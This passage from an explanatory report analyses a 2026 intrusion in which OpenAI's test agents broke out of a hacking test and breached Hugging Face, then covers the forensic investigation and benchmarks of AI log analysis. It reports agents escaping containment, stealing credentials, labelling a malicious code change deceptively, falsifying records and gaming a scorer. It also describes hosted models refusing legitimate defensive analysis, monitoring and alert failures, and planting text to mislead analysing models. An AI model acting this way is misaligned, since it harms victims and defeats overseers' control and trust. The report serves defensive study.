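The noise gave Hugging Face more to detect, but the company says it also hid the successful path among thousands of failed ones. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts, but nobody raised their priority or connected them while the attack was running. Hugging Face, however, said in its first disclosure that correlating signals exposed the compromise. Both accounts can be true if the signals were correlated only after the attack ended.

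Activity at software speed is also becoming a less reliable sign of an attack. AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for CrowdStrike's threat hunters as manual activity does. The company attributes this to the widespread adoption of AI, which makes it harder to tell an attack from an employee's agent doing legitimate work.

Nobody has published an error rate for human intruders to compare with the agents', but the agents' mistakes do look different. Claude invented credentials in the 2025 campaign, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, and JADEPUFFER's agent discarded the key needed to restore the victim's data. Knostic's notes on Hugging Face also mention "hallucinated output at scale".

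Neither the lost key nor the imaginary check produced an error message for the agents to act on. A human accomplice might have asked how the victim would get the data back.

### Finding out who is responsible

Investigators often identify human groups by their habits. Anthropic linked the 2025 campaign to China partly through working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays, none of which an agent needs. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) report that agents in the campaigns they tracked used standard tools but left distinct traces. Such traces can show that an agent was at work, but they may not identify who ran it, because many people could be using the same agent.

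Cardiet (2026), in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, goes further and argues that there may be no threat actor to name. Her claim that investigators identified the source only because OpenAI came forward is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence but had not drawn the right conclusion from it. On 20 July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that the company had probably caught the attack before the "initiating humans" became involved. OpenAI disclosed the next day that no human attacker had been waiting to take over.

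The mistake matters because defenders use attribution to predict what an intruder will do next. They can expect a ransomware gang to seek money and a spy to seek secrets, but hardly anybody would have guessed that this intruder was trying to find out how its test was graded.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Autonomy | Speed | Coordination | Errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | People approved the main stages | One to six hours of AI work before a review | Subagents in a framework people built | Invented credentials, false successes | About 30 targets, a "handful" breached |
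| Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | One person or a small group used two AI services | About seven weeks | No agent group reported | Repeated script failures in a linked attack | Nine agencies reportedly breached, though two bodies dismissed the reports |
| Programming server, May 2026 | Agent led everything after entry | Under an hour | No agent group reported | None reported | Internal database copied |
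| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | Agent ran the attack after a person chose the target | About 30 minutes on the production database | No agent group reported | Lost the encryption key | Databases deleted, recovery impossible even after payment |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents chose the target and the steps | Under four hours from first command to control of a machine | About 700 agents shared findings | False belief about the scorer | Credentials, private test data and source code stolen |

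In these five cases, the more autonomous intrusions were not faster. The two fastest involved a single attack on poorly protected systems. The Hugging Face intrusion took longer but got past far more obstacles. Security companies and researchers chose which cases to publish, so the table is weak evidence of how often agents fail.

### Whether familiar defences are enough

Nearly everybody who has analysed the Hugging Face case agrees that its individual techniques were familiar. They disagree about what follows for defenders.

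One side argues that old defences suffice if organisations apply them fully. A permission that denies a request will deny it however many times an agent tries, so an attacker gains nothing by persisting. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center commentary, AI is changing the speed and cost of attacks but "not rewriting their physics", and the remedies are the same as before, such as minimal permissions and short-lived credentials. Sophos, a security company, likewise says the fundamentals "still decide the outcome". On this view, talk of a new kind of threat distracts organisations from the mistakes that let intruders in.

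The other side points out that most defences do not block attackers outright. Organisations also rely on attackers overlooking a badly configured machine, or pausing long enough for somebody to read an alert. Rapid7, another security company, argues that human attackers naturally pause between stages, which gives defenders chances to intervene, and that agents remove those chances. No large organisation can keep its defences fully applied for long, because its systems keep changing. OpenAI notes that a gap can result from several unrelated changes over days or weeks. A human attacker might never find such a gap, while a group of agents can keep checking for one.

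JADEPUFFER fits the first argument well, because routine precautions would have blocked both of its ways in. At Hugging Face, ordinary permissions stopped some agents, and a properly restricted credential would have slowed the rest. But patching would not have kept the agents out, because they got in through flaws that had no fix.

SANS also argues that the strongest models solve only about 10 to 20% of exploitation tasks in tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI's later figures are much higher, which weakens this argument. Its records show that at least one model gave a correct answer on at least one attempt for 700 of the 898 tasks (78%), though some of those answers may have come from cheating.

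Rapid7's argument about lost pauses doesn't fit the Hugging Face intrusion very well either. Eleven and a half hours passed between the first leaked secrets and the first command on a worker, and more than six more passed before the agents used the shared credential. A person could have intervened if anyone had recognised what the alerts meant. JADEPUFFER left defenders only about half an hour, but the average criminal group in CrowdStrike's data leaves about the same, so defenders who depend on a person reading each alert were already at risk before attackers used agents.

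A CyberScoop commentary puts the second argument differently: OpenAI and Hugging Face had each made reasonable choices, which failed only when an automated system probed them thousands of times. That is a fair account of a software service with an unknown flaw, but it is too generous to OpenAI, which resumed its tests days after agents had taken over an earlier version of the same service, and to Hugging Face, which had a shared administrator credential.

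The second argument holds in a narrower form. Agents weaken any defence that depends on the attacker missing something or giving up, but a control that reliably blocks access keeps its value. Nobody has compared a human team and a group of agents attacking the same live company, so the size of the change is a guess. The difference is probably one of degree, but large enough to change what defenders should spend money on.

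OpenAI recommends that companies continuously run their own agents against their own systems to check that important protections still hold. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, says that AI developers who rely on secure test environments alone to contain their models face a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. A company defending itself against outsiders has even fewer options, because it can't retrain the attacker's model and can only improve its own barriers.

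## How Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with an open-weight model

Hugging Face's security software raised alerts during the attack, but the agents kept working until Monday 13 July, when the security team cut their access. The first production secrets had leaked early on Saturday. Hugging Face's disclosure, published that Thursday, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", so staff probably recognised the attack on Monday or shortly before. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from the software and how much from the staff without knowing when the first alert was raised and when someone first reacted to one.

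### Alerts that reached nobody in time

AI triage of the telemetry eventually exposed the intruder, but accounts differ on why nobody acted sooner. noze attributes the delay to a failure to connect the signals. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the AI system did connect the signals but failed to alert the on-call team.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". This change fits the second account a little better, because paging helps only after software has rated a signal as severe. The phrase "any day of the week" also suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

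Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, writes for SANS that the agents' early reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. Lee co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which draws on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's response team, according to the alliance's press release (2026).

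A company could lower its alert thresholds, but its staff would then get many more false alerts. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and fake systems. No employee has a reason to touch them, so a single use is strong evidence of an intruder. Fake credentials would probably have exposed OpenAI's agents, which routinely tested the credentials they found.

### What OpenAI did with its three alerts

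OpenAI had warnings before Hugging Face did. Its technical report describes three alerts, two of which came before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems.

| Alert | What responders found | What they did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents from ExploitGym scanning the research network | Advised that the run could continue | The agents kept administrator access to the software service for another week |
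| 5 July | An unauthorised administrator account on that service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July | Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the service | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | Agents read 956 stored secrets in the meantime |

On 27 June, responders established that the agents were using the software service as a message board and as a way further into the network. They therefore knew about two essential parts of the later attack two weeks before it reached Hugging Face, but the test continued. As of 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed, so the first responders' findings had evidently not spread far inside OpenAI.

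The second alert depended partly on luck, because staff discovered the agents' administrator access only while recovering the overloaded service. Quieter agents might have gone unnoticed for longer. Responders then closed the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. The repair was competent but fixed only one flaw, and after OpenAI restarted the test, the agents found another within about a day.

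OpenAI's real failure of detection came between 8 and 19 July, a period in which its report lists no alert.

An alert finally came on 19 July, but the response was too slow to protect OpenAI's own systems. That afternoon, the agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, the kind of tool that had raised the alert. They also took full control of a machine that the software service ran on. Early the next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 of the storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

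OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring finds worrying behaviour. If the staff it pages can't establish within 30 minutes that a flag is false, they are supposed to pause the work. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for. An earlier page would also have made little difference if the person answering it had made the same decision as on 27 June.

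### From the agents' log to a timeline

Hugging Face's security team contained the intrusion, and GLM-5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), then helped to investigate it. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* reports this order correctly. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, wrongly credits the model with containing the attack.

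According to the summary that Schneier quotes, the best evidence was the log that Hugging Face recovered from the agents' outside base. Defenders normally have to infer an intruder's commands from their effects, but here investigators could read the commands themselves, including the thousands that failed. Hugging Face used analysis agents to examine the whole log.

Much of the logged traffic was unreadable at first because the agents had compressed and scrambled the data they sent out. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding the traffic. According to noze, GLM-5.2 worked on the scrambling scheme and decoded the hidden material. It also helped build an interface for examining the agents' activity.

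Suppose decoding reveals 200 stolen credentials, but the plain search finds only 50 of them. A team that relied on the plain search would replace those 50 and leave the intruder with 150 that might still work. Hugging Face reduced this risk by also replacing credentials as a precaution, which protects against thefts that no search finds. Even decoding may have missed something, since Swarm traces found a list of attack links in September that was new to Hugging Face.

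Hugging Face grouped the actions into roughly 6,280 clusters, which made the log more manageable because an analyst can treat a dozen attempts at the same thing as one item.

Investigators also had to match the agents' log to Hugging Face's own records. The log shows what the agents tried, but a command to copy a database may fail or return far less than the agent expected. Network records show how much data left the network, and investigators used them to rule out bulk copying of one internal database.

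Putting the matched events in order produced the timeline. From the same material, the analysis agents listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and extracted indicators of compromise. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that, after publication, Hugging Face corrected its wording on the timeline to separate the four and a half days of recovered activity from the shorter time the intruding agents spent inside its systems.

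They also tried to separate real damage from what Hugging Face calls "decoy activity". Much of the misleading material was probably accidental, although the word "decoy" implies deliberate deception. Lee describes a log full of agents' monologues and test code that resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. The agents had a lot of hacking code because they were taking a hacking test.

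Hugging Face says its analysis separated the real damage from the rest. Lee, however, writes that the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not distinguish the scattered test code from real rootkits. Staff may have rebuilt the machines before the analysis was ready, or may not have trusted it enough to leave a doubtful machine running. Either would have been sensible, but the rebuild suggests that the AI analysis had not settled which rootkits were real by the time staff had to decide whether to rebuild.

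The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem lists three measures that worked: replacing credentials in bulk, rebuilding from clean copies, and using AI to reconstruct the timeline of the intrusion. A company can take the first two without knowing exactly what the intruder did, but it needs the timeline to find out what data it lost and whom it has to tell.

### Hours instead of days

Hugging Face says that AI let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This is the company's own estimate, and nobody gave the same log to a team of human analysts for comparison. The disclosure also doesn't state how many people worked on the analysis or when they started and finished.

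The earlier illustration of one minute per item makes the claim believable when extended to clusters and to a team of analysts:

| Material | Items | Reading time | Team of five, eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every recovered action | 17,613 | About 294 hours | More than seven days |
| One item per cluster | About 6,280 | About 105 hours | Between two and three days |

"Days" is therefore a fair description of how long the job would take a human team, even if the team received the log already grouped. The illustration leaves out the decoding, which an analyst could not have done by reading faster, and the filtering, which would have saved a team much of the reading, so the actual time saved could be larger or smaller.

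The estimate also covers only part of the investigation. When Hugging Face published it on 16 July, the company was still working out whether the attack had affected partner or customer data. The detailed timeline appeared eleven days later. It is unclear whether "hours" includes the time lost on models that blocked the work.

Hugging Face adds that its approach let it "match the adversary's speed". The adversary had lost access to the network by the time of the forensic review, but speed still mattered while any stolen credential remained valid. The amount of evidence is also likely to grow. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Hugging Face says AI agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

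### Why the hosted models blocked the work

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after first trying hosted models, which it did not name in its disclosure. Fortune (2026) later identified them as Anthropic's, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* specifies Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face had to submit large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and command-and-control data for the analysis. According to noze's summary, the guardrails treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. Anthropic does not intend to block such analysis on Claude Fable 5, so the requests probably fell within its safety margin.

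The accounts do not make clear which kind of guardrail stopped Hugging Face's requests. Hugging Face writes that the providers' guardrails blocked them, which could mean filters outside the model, but Lee writes that the models refused, which sounds more like refusal training. An analyst can sometimes get around refusal training by rewording a request, but may need the provider's help with a filter. Hugging Face also has not reported how many requests it made or what share failed.

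Hugging Face ran its own copy of GLM-5.2, so no provider could screen its requests. Any refusal training left in the weights evidently did not stop the investigation, though a different open-weight model might have refused.

Hugging Face had a commercial interest in giving this account, because its business depends on people using open-weight models. Its central claim is still credible, because Anthropic openly accepts that its own safety margin blocks some legitimate work.

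### What running the model locally involved

Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also let Hugging Face analyse the logs without sending them to an American provider or to Z.ai. The logs contained stolen credentials, some of which may still have worked during the investigation. Using a hosted model would have put more copies of those credentials on another company's systems.

If Hugging Face had chosen an OpenAI model for the analysis, and the model had not refused, Hugging Face would have unknowingly sent the evidence to OpenAI, the owner of the attacking agent.

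Running the model locally requires a lot of memory. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. Hugging Face used a quantised version, which stores each parameter with less precision to save memory. At four bits each, the parameters occupy about 372 gigabytes, compared with nearly 1.5 terabytes at the more common sixteen bits. The model needs additional memory for the text it is processing.

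Little is documented about the hardware used. One reader commented under Hugging Face's disclosure that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, were enough for forensic work with GLM-5.2. Four of them have 512 gigabytes of memory in total, so the compressed model would fit. The reader didn't say how fast the model ran, and a model that fits in memory may still be too slow to analyse thousands of actions in an afternoon.

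### How often models refuse defenders

Hugging Face's experience does not show how common such refusals are. The best measurements come from Campbell and colleagues, whose models refused 12.2% of prompts from a cyber defence competition. The rate varied greatly between tasks:

| Defensive task | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
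| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero for log analysis comes partly from how the researchers sorted the prompts. They used keywords and put each prompt in the first matching category on their list, where log analysis came last. A request to analyse a log containing the word "exploit" would have counted as vulnerability assessment, and one that mentioned malware as malware analysis.

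Of the three models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, 6.6%. Choosing an open-weight model reduced refusals in this test but did not eliminate them.

The true refusal rates were probably lower. The researchers used software to recognise refusals from typical phrases, then had people check 200 responses. The software counted half of these as refusals, while the people counted 35%. The study describes the 200 responses as a random sample, but they were not typical of the full set, of which the software flagged only 12.2%. The other rates therefore can't simply be reduced by the same proportion.

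The study also doesn't establish how much the refusals hurt the defenders. The researchers write that they compared teams' refusal rates with their competition scores, but they report no result.

Refusals could do more harm when agents carry out the analysis. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused question, while an agent may fail silently and report that it has finished. If an agent examined Hugging Face's 6,280 clusters one by one, using a model that refused at the study's average rate, about 770 clusters would be missing from the timeline. At the 30.5% rate for prompts containing attack words, about 1,900 would be missing, and these would tend to be the clusters with the most obvious attack material.

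Guardrails can also let harmful requests through. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two versions of a request to collect files containing credentials from a company's cloud storage and then erase the activity logs. The versions asked for identical actions and differed only in their introductions, but all three models refused one and complied with the other. An attacker who words a request carefully may therefore get more help from a model than an investigator who pastes in the evidence.

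### Preparing a model before it is needed

Hugging Face advises defenders to check a capable model that they can run on their own infrastructure, and have it ready, before an incident. It adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was sharing its feedback with the providers. Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage group because it could monitor a hosted model, and defenders can keep a local model as a backup without weakening that monitoring.

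A company could instead ask a provider to relax its restrictions through vetted access. Lee doubts that this is enough in an emergency: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He is right about a company that has not yet applied, and even an approved company has to send its logs to the provider.

In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia gives more everyday reasons for using local models. Forensic analysts process huge amounts of data, so a local model can cost them less, and they avoid a provider's limits on how quickly they can send requests. She teaches a course on using local models in investigations, so she has an interest in recommending them. But she advises against using only local models, because the leading hosted ones are usually better, and she notes that many workflows can switch between the two.

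noze suggests that a company's incident response plan should name the model to use when the usual one refuses, and that staff should test it beforehand. The test needs to include real attack material. A hosted model that summarises last month's ordinary logs without complaint might still block the logs that matter, as the results from Campbell and colleagues suggest. Staff would also need to check that the local model's answers are correct, since a model that accepts every request can still misread the evidence.

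Hugging Face can follow this advice more easily than most companies because it already had suitable computers and people who knew how to run large models on them. In a comment on the disclosure, another reader asked whether a model with 27 billion parameters, less than a twenty-seventh the size of GLM-5.2, would be good enough for an organisation with less hardware. Hugging Face's case doesn't show whether it would be, because the company reported using only the larger model.

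Larkfield Tiles, the invented wholesaler, would probably not buy several expensive machines for an attack it might suffer once in several years. It could run an open-weight model on rented computers instead. That would avoid the model provider's filters, but the logs would leave Larkfield's premises, and the company would have to use an account that the intruder had not taken over. An incident response firm could spread the cost of a local model over many clients. Larkfield would then need to ask the firm, before signing a contract, which model it uses and whether it has tried that model on records from a real attack.

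## How reliably AI reads records of attacker activity

Hugging Face's accounts of its own analysis give no error rate for GLM-5.2. Wijk and colleagues document their outside investigation of OpenAI's agents much better, explaining how they used AI to read the evidence and listing many of the mistakes it made.

The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which used roughly $400,000 in model credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. The model's cyber filters interfered with the work at first, as hosted models' guardrails had for Hugging Face, but OpenAI let these investigators, who were working in its building, use the model without the filters.

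### How the investigators sorted the evidence

The message board's contents came as 1.2 million entries because agents had cut their files into small pieces to post them. With help from AI agents, the investigators wrote pattern-matching rules to put the pieces back together and sort the other messages by their opening words. For instance, a message that began with "ask" or "help" counted as a question or request. Using these rules, the investigators identified 5,855 files and sorted about 70,000 other messages, but almost 82,000 entries remained unsorted. Most of these looked like stray pieces of files, though some were ordinary messages.

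The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to work out what an agent was trying to do, because fixed rules can't establish that. They ran 12 sweeps of the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or attacking Hugging Face. The model went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from one to five. Another AI agent read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, then wrote up its conclusions.

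People checked this work by reading messages and passages, and by testing it against facts they could establish separately. For example, the transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from points where an agent had happened to see the time. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 of these known times, one at a time, and estimated them again. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to be close together, so the test is a weak guide to accuracy in parts of a transcript that have few of them.

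The investigators also picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the action that posted each one. It found the exact action for 93 and the probable author of six more, which is good evidence that the set of transcripts was nearly complete. In an earlier search, when the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, the AI traced three of 15 messages about Hugging Face to their authors. OpenAI traced six by searching the same transcripts more thoroughly. The first search had therefore missed at least half of the messages that could be traced, and nobody could have known that from its result alone.

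The written conclusions were harder to check. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators ran out of time to read much of the output of three sweeps.

### Missed events, invented findings and false confidence

Agents had falsified some of their own records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. A reconstruction based on logs can therefore be wrong even if the reader makes no mistakes, unless investigators can check it against records the intruder could not alter. An early sweep for deception missed the falsification, and a later one designed to find it still missed several cases. An analysis agent also left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

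The AI also reported things that were not there. A search for agents that had considered alerting a person returned ten hits, of which three to six were genuine. One analysis agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

Some results depended heavily on how the investigators worded the question. In one sweep, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. The classifier that sorted messages by topic could not reliably tell attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the test's scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories.

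The errors of judgement were worse, because they were harder to spot. One of OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had labelled it as temporary diagnostics. The AI agent that summarised this did not make clear that the change was malicious and the label deceptive. The investigators then had another AI agent review the case, and it suggested that the summary might have been too harsh because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

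Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the attack and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They worry that this made their own view of the agents too charitable. The choice of model was also awkward because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They did not catch it in a specific lie, but they were not confident that they would have noticed one.

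They believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that no investigation on this scale would have been possible in six days without AI. Both claims seem right. The AI was very useful for finding passages that people should read, but its explanations of them were much less trustworthy.

### Tests with known answers

There is no complete list of what the attacker did in a real intrusion, so nobody can calculate what share of it an AI investigator missed. Researchers instead simulate attacks, so that they know what the attacker did, and ask models about the records.

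Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, simulated eight attacks on a fictional company that Microsoft uses for product demonstrations, modelling each on a real attack. They collected 57 tables of logs, generated 7,542 questions and used 589 of them for testing. Each question starts from one alert and asks for a fact connected with another alert. The model has to find the answer by querying the database, without being told how the tables are organised.

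In one example, the model has to find an account's security identifier, the unique code Windows assigns to it. The reference solution finds the user's ID, then uses it to look up the identifier. OpenAI's GPT-4o took a longer route. It found the user's ID in the sign-in logs, searched two sets of email logs for a related message, and used that message to find the correct identifier. Human analysts often work in much the same way, following one clue to the next.

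A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer that contains a useful clue gets partial credit. In the 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest with an average of 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. Because the averages include partial credit, at most 61% of the best model's answers were fully correct. The newest models tested are from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

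The researchers also varied the database's contents. GPT-4o scored 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, 0.213 with raw logs alone and 0.459 with alerts alone. The alerts-only score overstates its ability, because the questions were built from alerts. These differences still suggest that an AI investigator relies on ordinary detection software to flag something first, and that unrelated records make it less accurate.

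*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a project by Meta and CrowdStrike, tested a narrower skill, because the researchers gave the model the relevant record and it didn't have to search for anything. For the malware half of the test, they ran real malicious programs in a sandbox and recorded which processes started, which files changed and which addresses the programs contacted. An example question gives one of those addresses and asks how an analyst should first check whether it belongs to the attacker's command and control.

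The questions are multiple choice, with up to ten options, several of which may be correct. Models answered between 23% and 34% of the 609 malware questions correctly. The other half of the test has 588 questions about 45 published threat reports. Models scored between 43% and 53% on these when given images of the pages, and five to ten percentage points higher when given extracted text.

These scores understate the models' ability, because a model that selects four of five correct options gets no credit. Random guessing would score under 2% on either half of the test, although Microsoft (2025) objects that multiple-choice tests invite guesswork. A better objection is that picking from a list is easier than deciding what to look for. Deason and colleagues accept that the format gives up some realism. They used Meta's Llama models to write the questions, which may have favoured those models.

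Microsoft's staff found a bug in the malware test. Deason and colleagues published corrected scores in late 2025, so earlier figures are out of date. The models tested predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the scores are poor evidence of what AI can do at the end of 2026. Models that reason at length before answering gained much less here than they do in mathematics or programming, a result that may still hold. The researchers attribute it to a lack of training on security analysis.

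### Finding an attack without a starting point

Both tests point the model towards something suspicious. Staff at Larkfield Tiles, the invented wholesaler, might have no alert to start from, only a day's logs and a feeling that something was wrong.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models between 75,000 and 135,000 Windows log records containing traces of real attack techniques. The models had to report the exact time of every malicious event, without guiding questions or hints. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the events on average, and no model found all of them in any run. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events for every attacker tactic, from initial access to theft. Opus reached that threshold for five of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it for none.

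Opus's two results are compatible only if the tactics it handled well accounted for few of the events. An analyst doesn't need every event to understand an attack, so the 3.8% figure probably understates how much a defender would have learned from the model. The answer key also came from Sigma rules, which describe suspicious log entries in a public format, so conventional software running the same rules should find nearly all the events at a tiny fraction of the cost. A sensible defender would run the rules first and then use the model to work out how the results fit together.

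In a later round covered by SecurityBrief, all 11 models failed. Simbian, the security company behind the test, says its own product reaches 95% accuracy by surrounding the model with a sophisticated harness. That figure isn't comparable with the test result, and it can't be judged without knowing what Simbian counted. If an intruder generated 2,000 of the two million records that Larkfield's machines produce in a day, a program that labelled every record harmless would be 99.9% accurate and would find nothing. Simbian also profits if customers conclude that a model alone is not enough.

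Hugging Face's task was easier than this one in one important way, because its main evidence was a log recovered from the agents' own base. GLM-5.2 did not have to distinguish the intruder's activity from a company's ordinary work, so success on that task is weak evidence that it could find an intruder in a normal log.

### Open-weight and hosted models

Three of the tests allow some comparison between models that anybody can download and models available only from a provider:

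| Test | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, average score out of 1 | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.606 | Qwen-3-235b-thinking: 0.302 |
| Chona and colleagues, malicious events found | Claude Opus 4.6: 3.8% | Kimi K2.5: lower |
| Graphistry, tasks solved out of 59 | Claude Opus in Graphistry's harness: 35 | GLM-5.2: 28 |

In tests by Wu and colleagues, the best open-weight model scored half as much as the best hosted one and barely more than GPT-4o (0.293), which is much older. These results are less encouraging than their statement that open models are rapidly catching up, though the two leading hosted models were newer than any open-weight model in the comparison. In the malware test by Deason and colleagues, all the models, including those from Meta and DeepSeek, scored within 11 percentage points of one another.

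Only the Graphistry test includes GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used. Graphistry, which makes software for security investigations, published its results in June 2026, a few weeks before the intrusion. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model and tied with some hosted set-ups. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) makes the stronger claim that it performs on par with leading American models. That claim is generous given the seven-task gap in the table, but the test had only 59 tasks, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

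The harness, meaning the software around the model, may also explain the gap. Graphistry's best-known result for Claude Opus used its own product, Louie.ai, so the comparison reflects the quality of both the model and the harness. Elastic, which makes log-search software, avoids this in its tests by giving every model the same agent, tools, data and prompts. A defender choosing a model could run the same kind of test on records from an old incident.

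The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), rated GLM-5.2's general cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which found 3.8% of the events in the unguided test. CAISI's summary doesn't establish that the similarity extends to reading logs. If it does, GLM-5.2 would read them about as well as the best hosted models of early 2026 and would still need a lot of help to find an intruder.

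These scores mattered less to Hugging Face's choice because the hosted models had blocked its requests. A model that solves 28 of 59 tasks was more useful to it than one it couldn't use.

### One missed credential and 350 wrong labels

If a model labels all 17,613 actions that Hugging Face recovered and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes about 350 errors. If these all involve failed probes, such as a scan labelled as a login attempt, the timeline will be slightly inaccurate, but the errors will have no other effect. If they are all false alarms, an analyst who spends five minutes on each will need about 29 hours to check them, which a small team could do in a day.

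In July the agents read a credential store that held 136 keys. A model that checked those keys one at a time, with the same 2% chance of overlooking each, would miss between two and three on average. Its chance of finding all of them would be 0.98 to the power of 136, or about 6%. The intruder would therefore very likely keep at least one working key, unless somebody replaced the keys anyway.

A single shared credential gave the agents administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters. If a model labelled 17,612 actions correctly, an accuracy of 99.99%, but its one mistake was to miss the theft of a credential like that, the intruder could still get back in.

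The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but they rarely are. An agent may read the whole store in one action, and a model that misinterpreted that action would miss all 136 keys. The 2% rate is also only an illustration. The published tests suggest that models miss far more when they have to search for the evidence themselves.

Larkfield would therefore do better to ask vendors what share of stolen credentials the model finds than to ask for its overall accuracy. It would also do better to set the model up to flag anything that might be a stolen credential, even if most of the flags turn out to be false. Adding a second reader that also misses 2% of keys would cut the expected number overlooked from nearly three to about 0.05, provided the two readers' mistakes are unrelated. A second copy of the same model may well miss the same keys, so the second reader should be something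 different, such as a person, another company's model or a plain search for text that looks like a key. Replacing credentials in bulk, as Hugging Face did, is even safer.

### Text that could mislead the analysing model

An intruder writes much of the material that investigators later read, including commands, file names, comments and messages. Most software does not process the meaning of this text, but a language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text and can confuse the two. An intruder could exploit this by leaving a note that presents the activity as an authorised test, or instructions to ignore certain records. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

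Defenders have already used the same weakness against attackers, as Sysdig did when it planted text for JADEPUFFER's agent. Text in a victim's files can steer an agent that reads them, and defenders' agents have no obvious protection against similar text in an intruder's files.

In the investigation at OpenAI, the malicious code change carried a harmless-looking label, and the AI summary did not make the deception clear. The label may not have caused the mistake, since GPT-5.6 Sol tended to side with the agents anyway, but an intruder could also benefit from that tendency. The agents' reasoning influenced the analysis even though they had not written it to persuade an investigator, and text written for that purpose could have a stronger effect. Wijk and colleagues also feared that reading about so much cooperation between agents might make GPT-5.6 Sol more inclined to cooperate with them.

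OpenAI's agents also tampered with their records to try to fool an AI reader, the test's automated scorer. None of this shows how often text planted in security logs would fool an AI, but it makes the risk more than hypothetical.

Groups of agents also produce a lot of confusing text without any plan to mislead investigators. Many messages on the board were requests to other agents, and an analysis agent has to treat each one as evidence instead of acting on it. Campbell and colleagues found that attack words make refusals more likely, so an intruder might stop a hosted model from reading a log by filling it with those words, without having to persuade the model of anything.

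A defender can limit the damage by restricting what the analysis agent can do. If the agent can only read copies of the logs and write a report, planted text may distort the report but can't make the agent close an alert, delete a record or shut down Larkfield's web shop. Somebody still has to check the report's main claims against evidence the intruder could not write, such as a network provider's record of how much data left the building.

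## How far open-weight models trail in attacking networks

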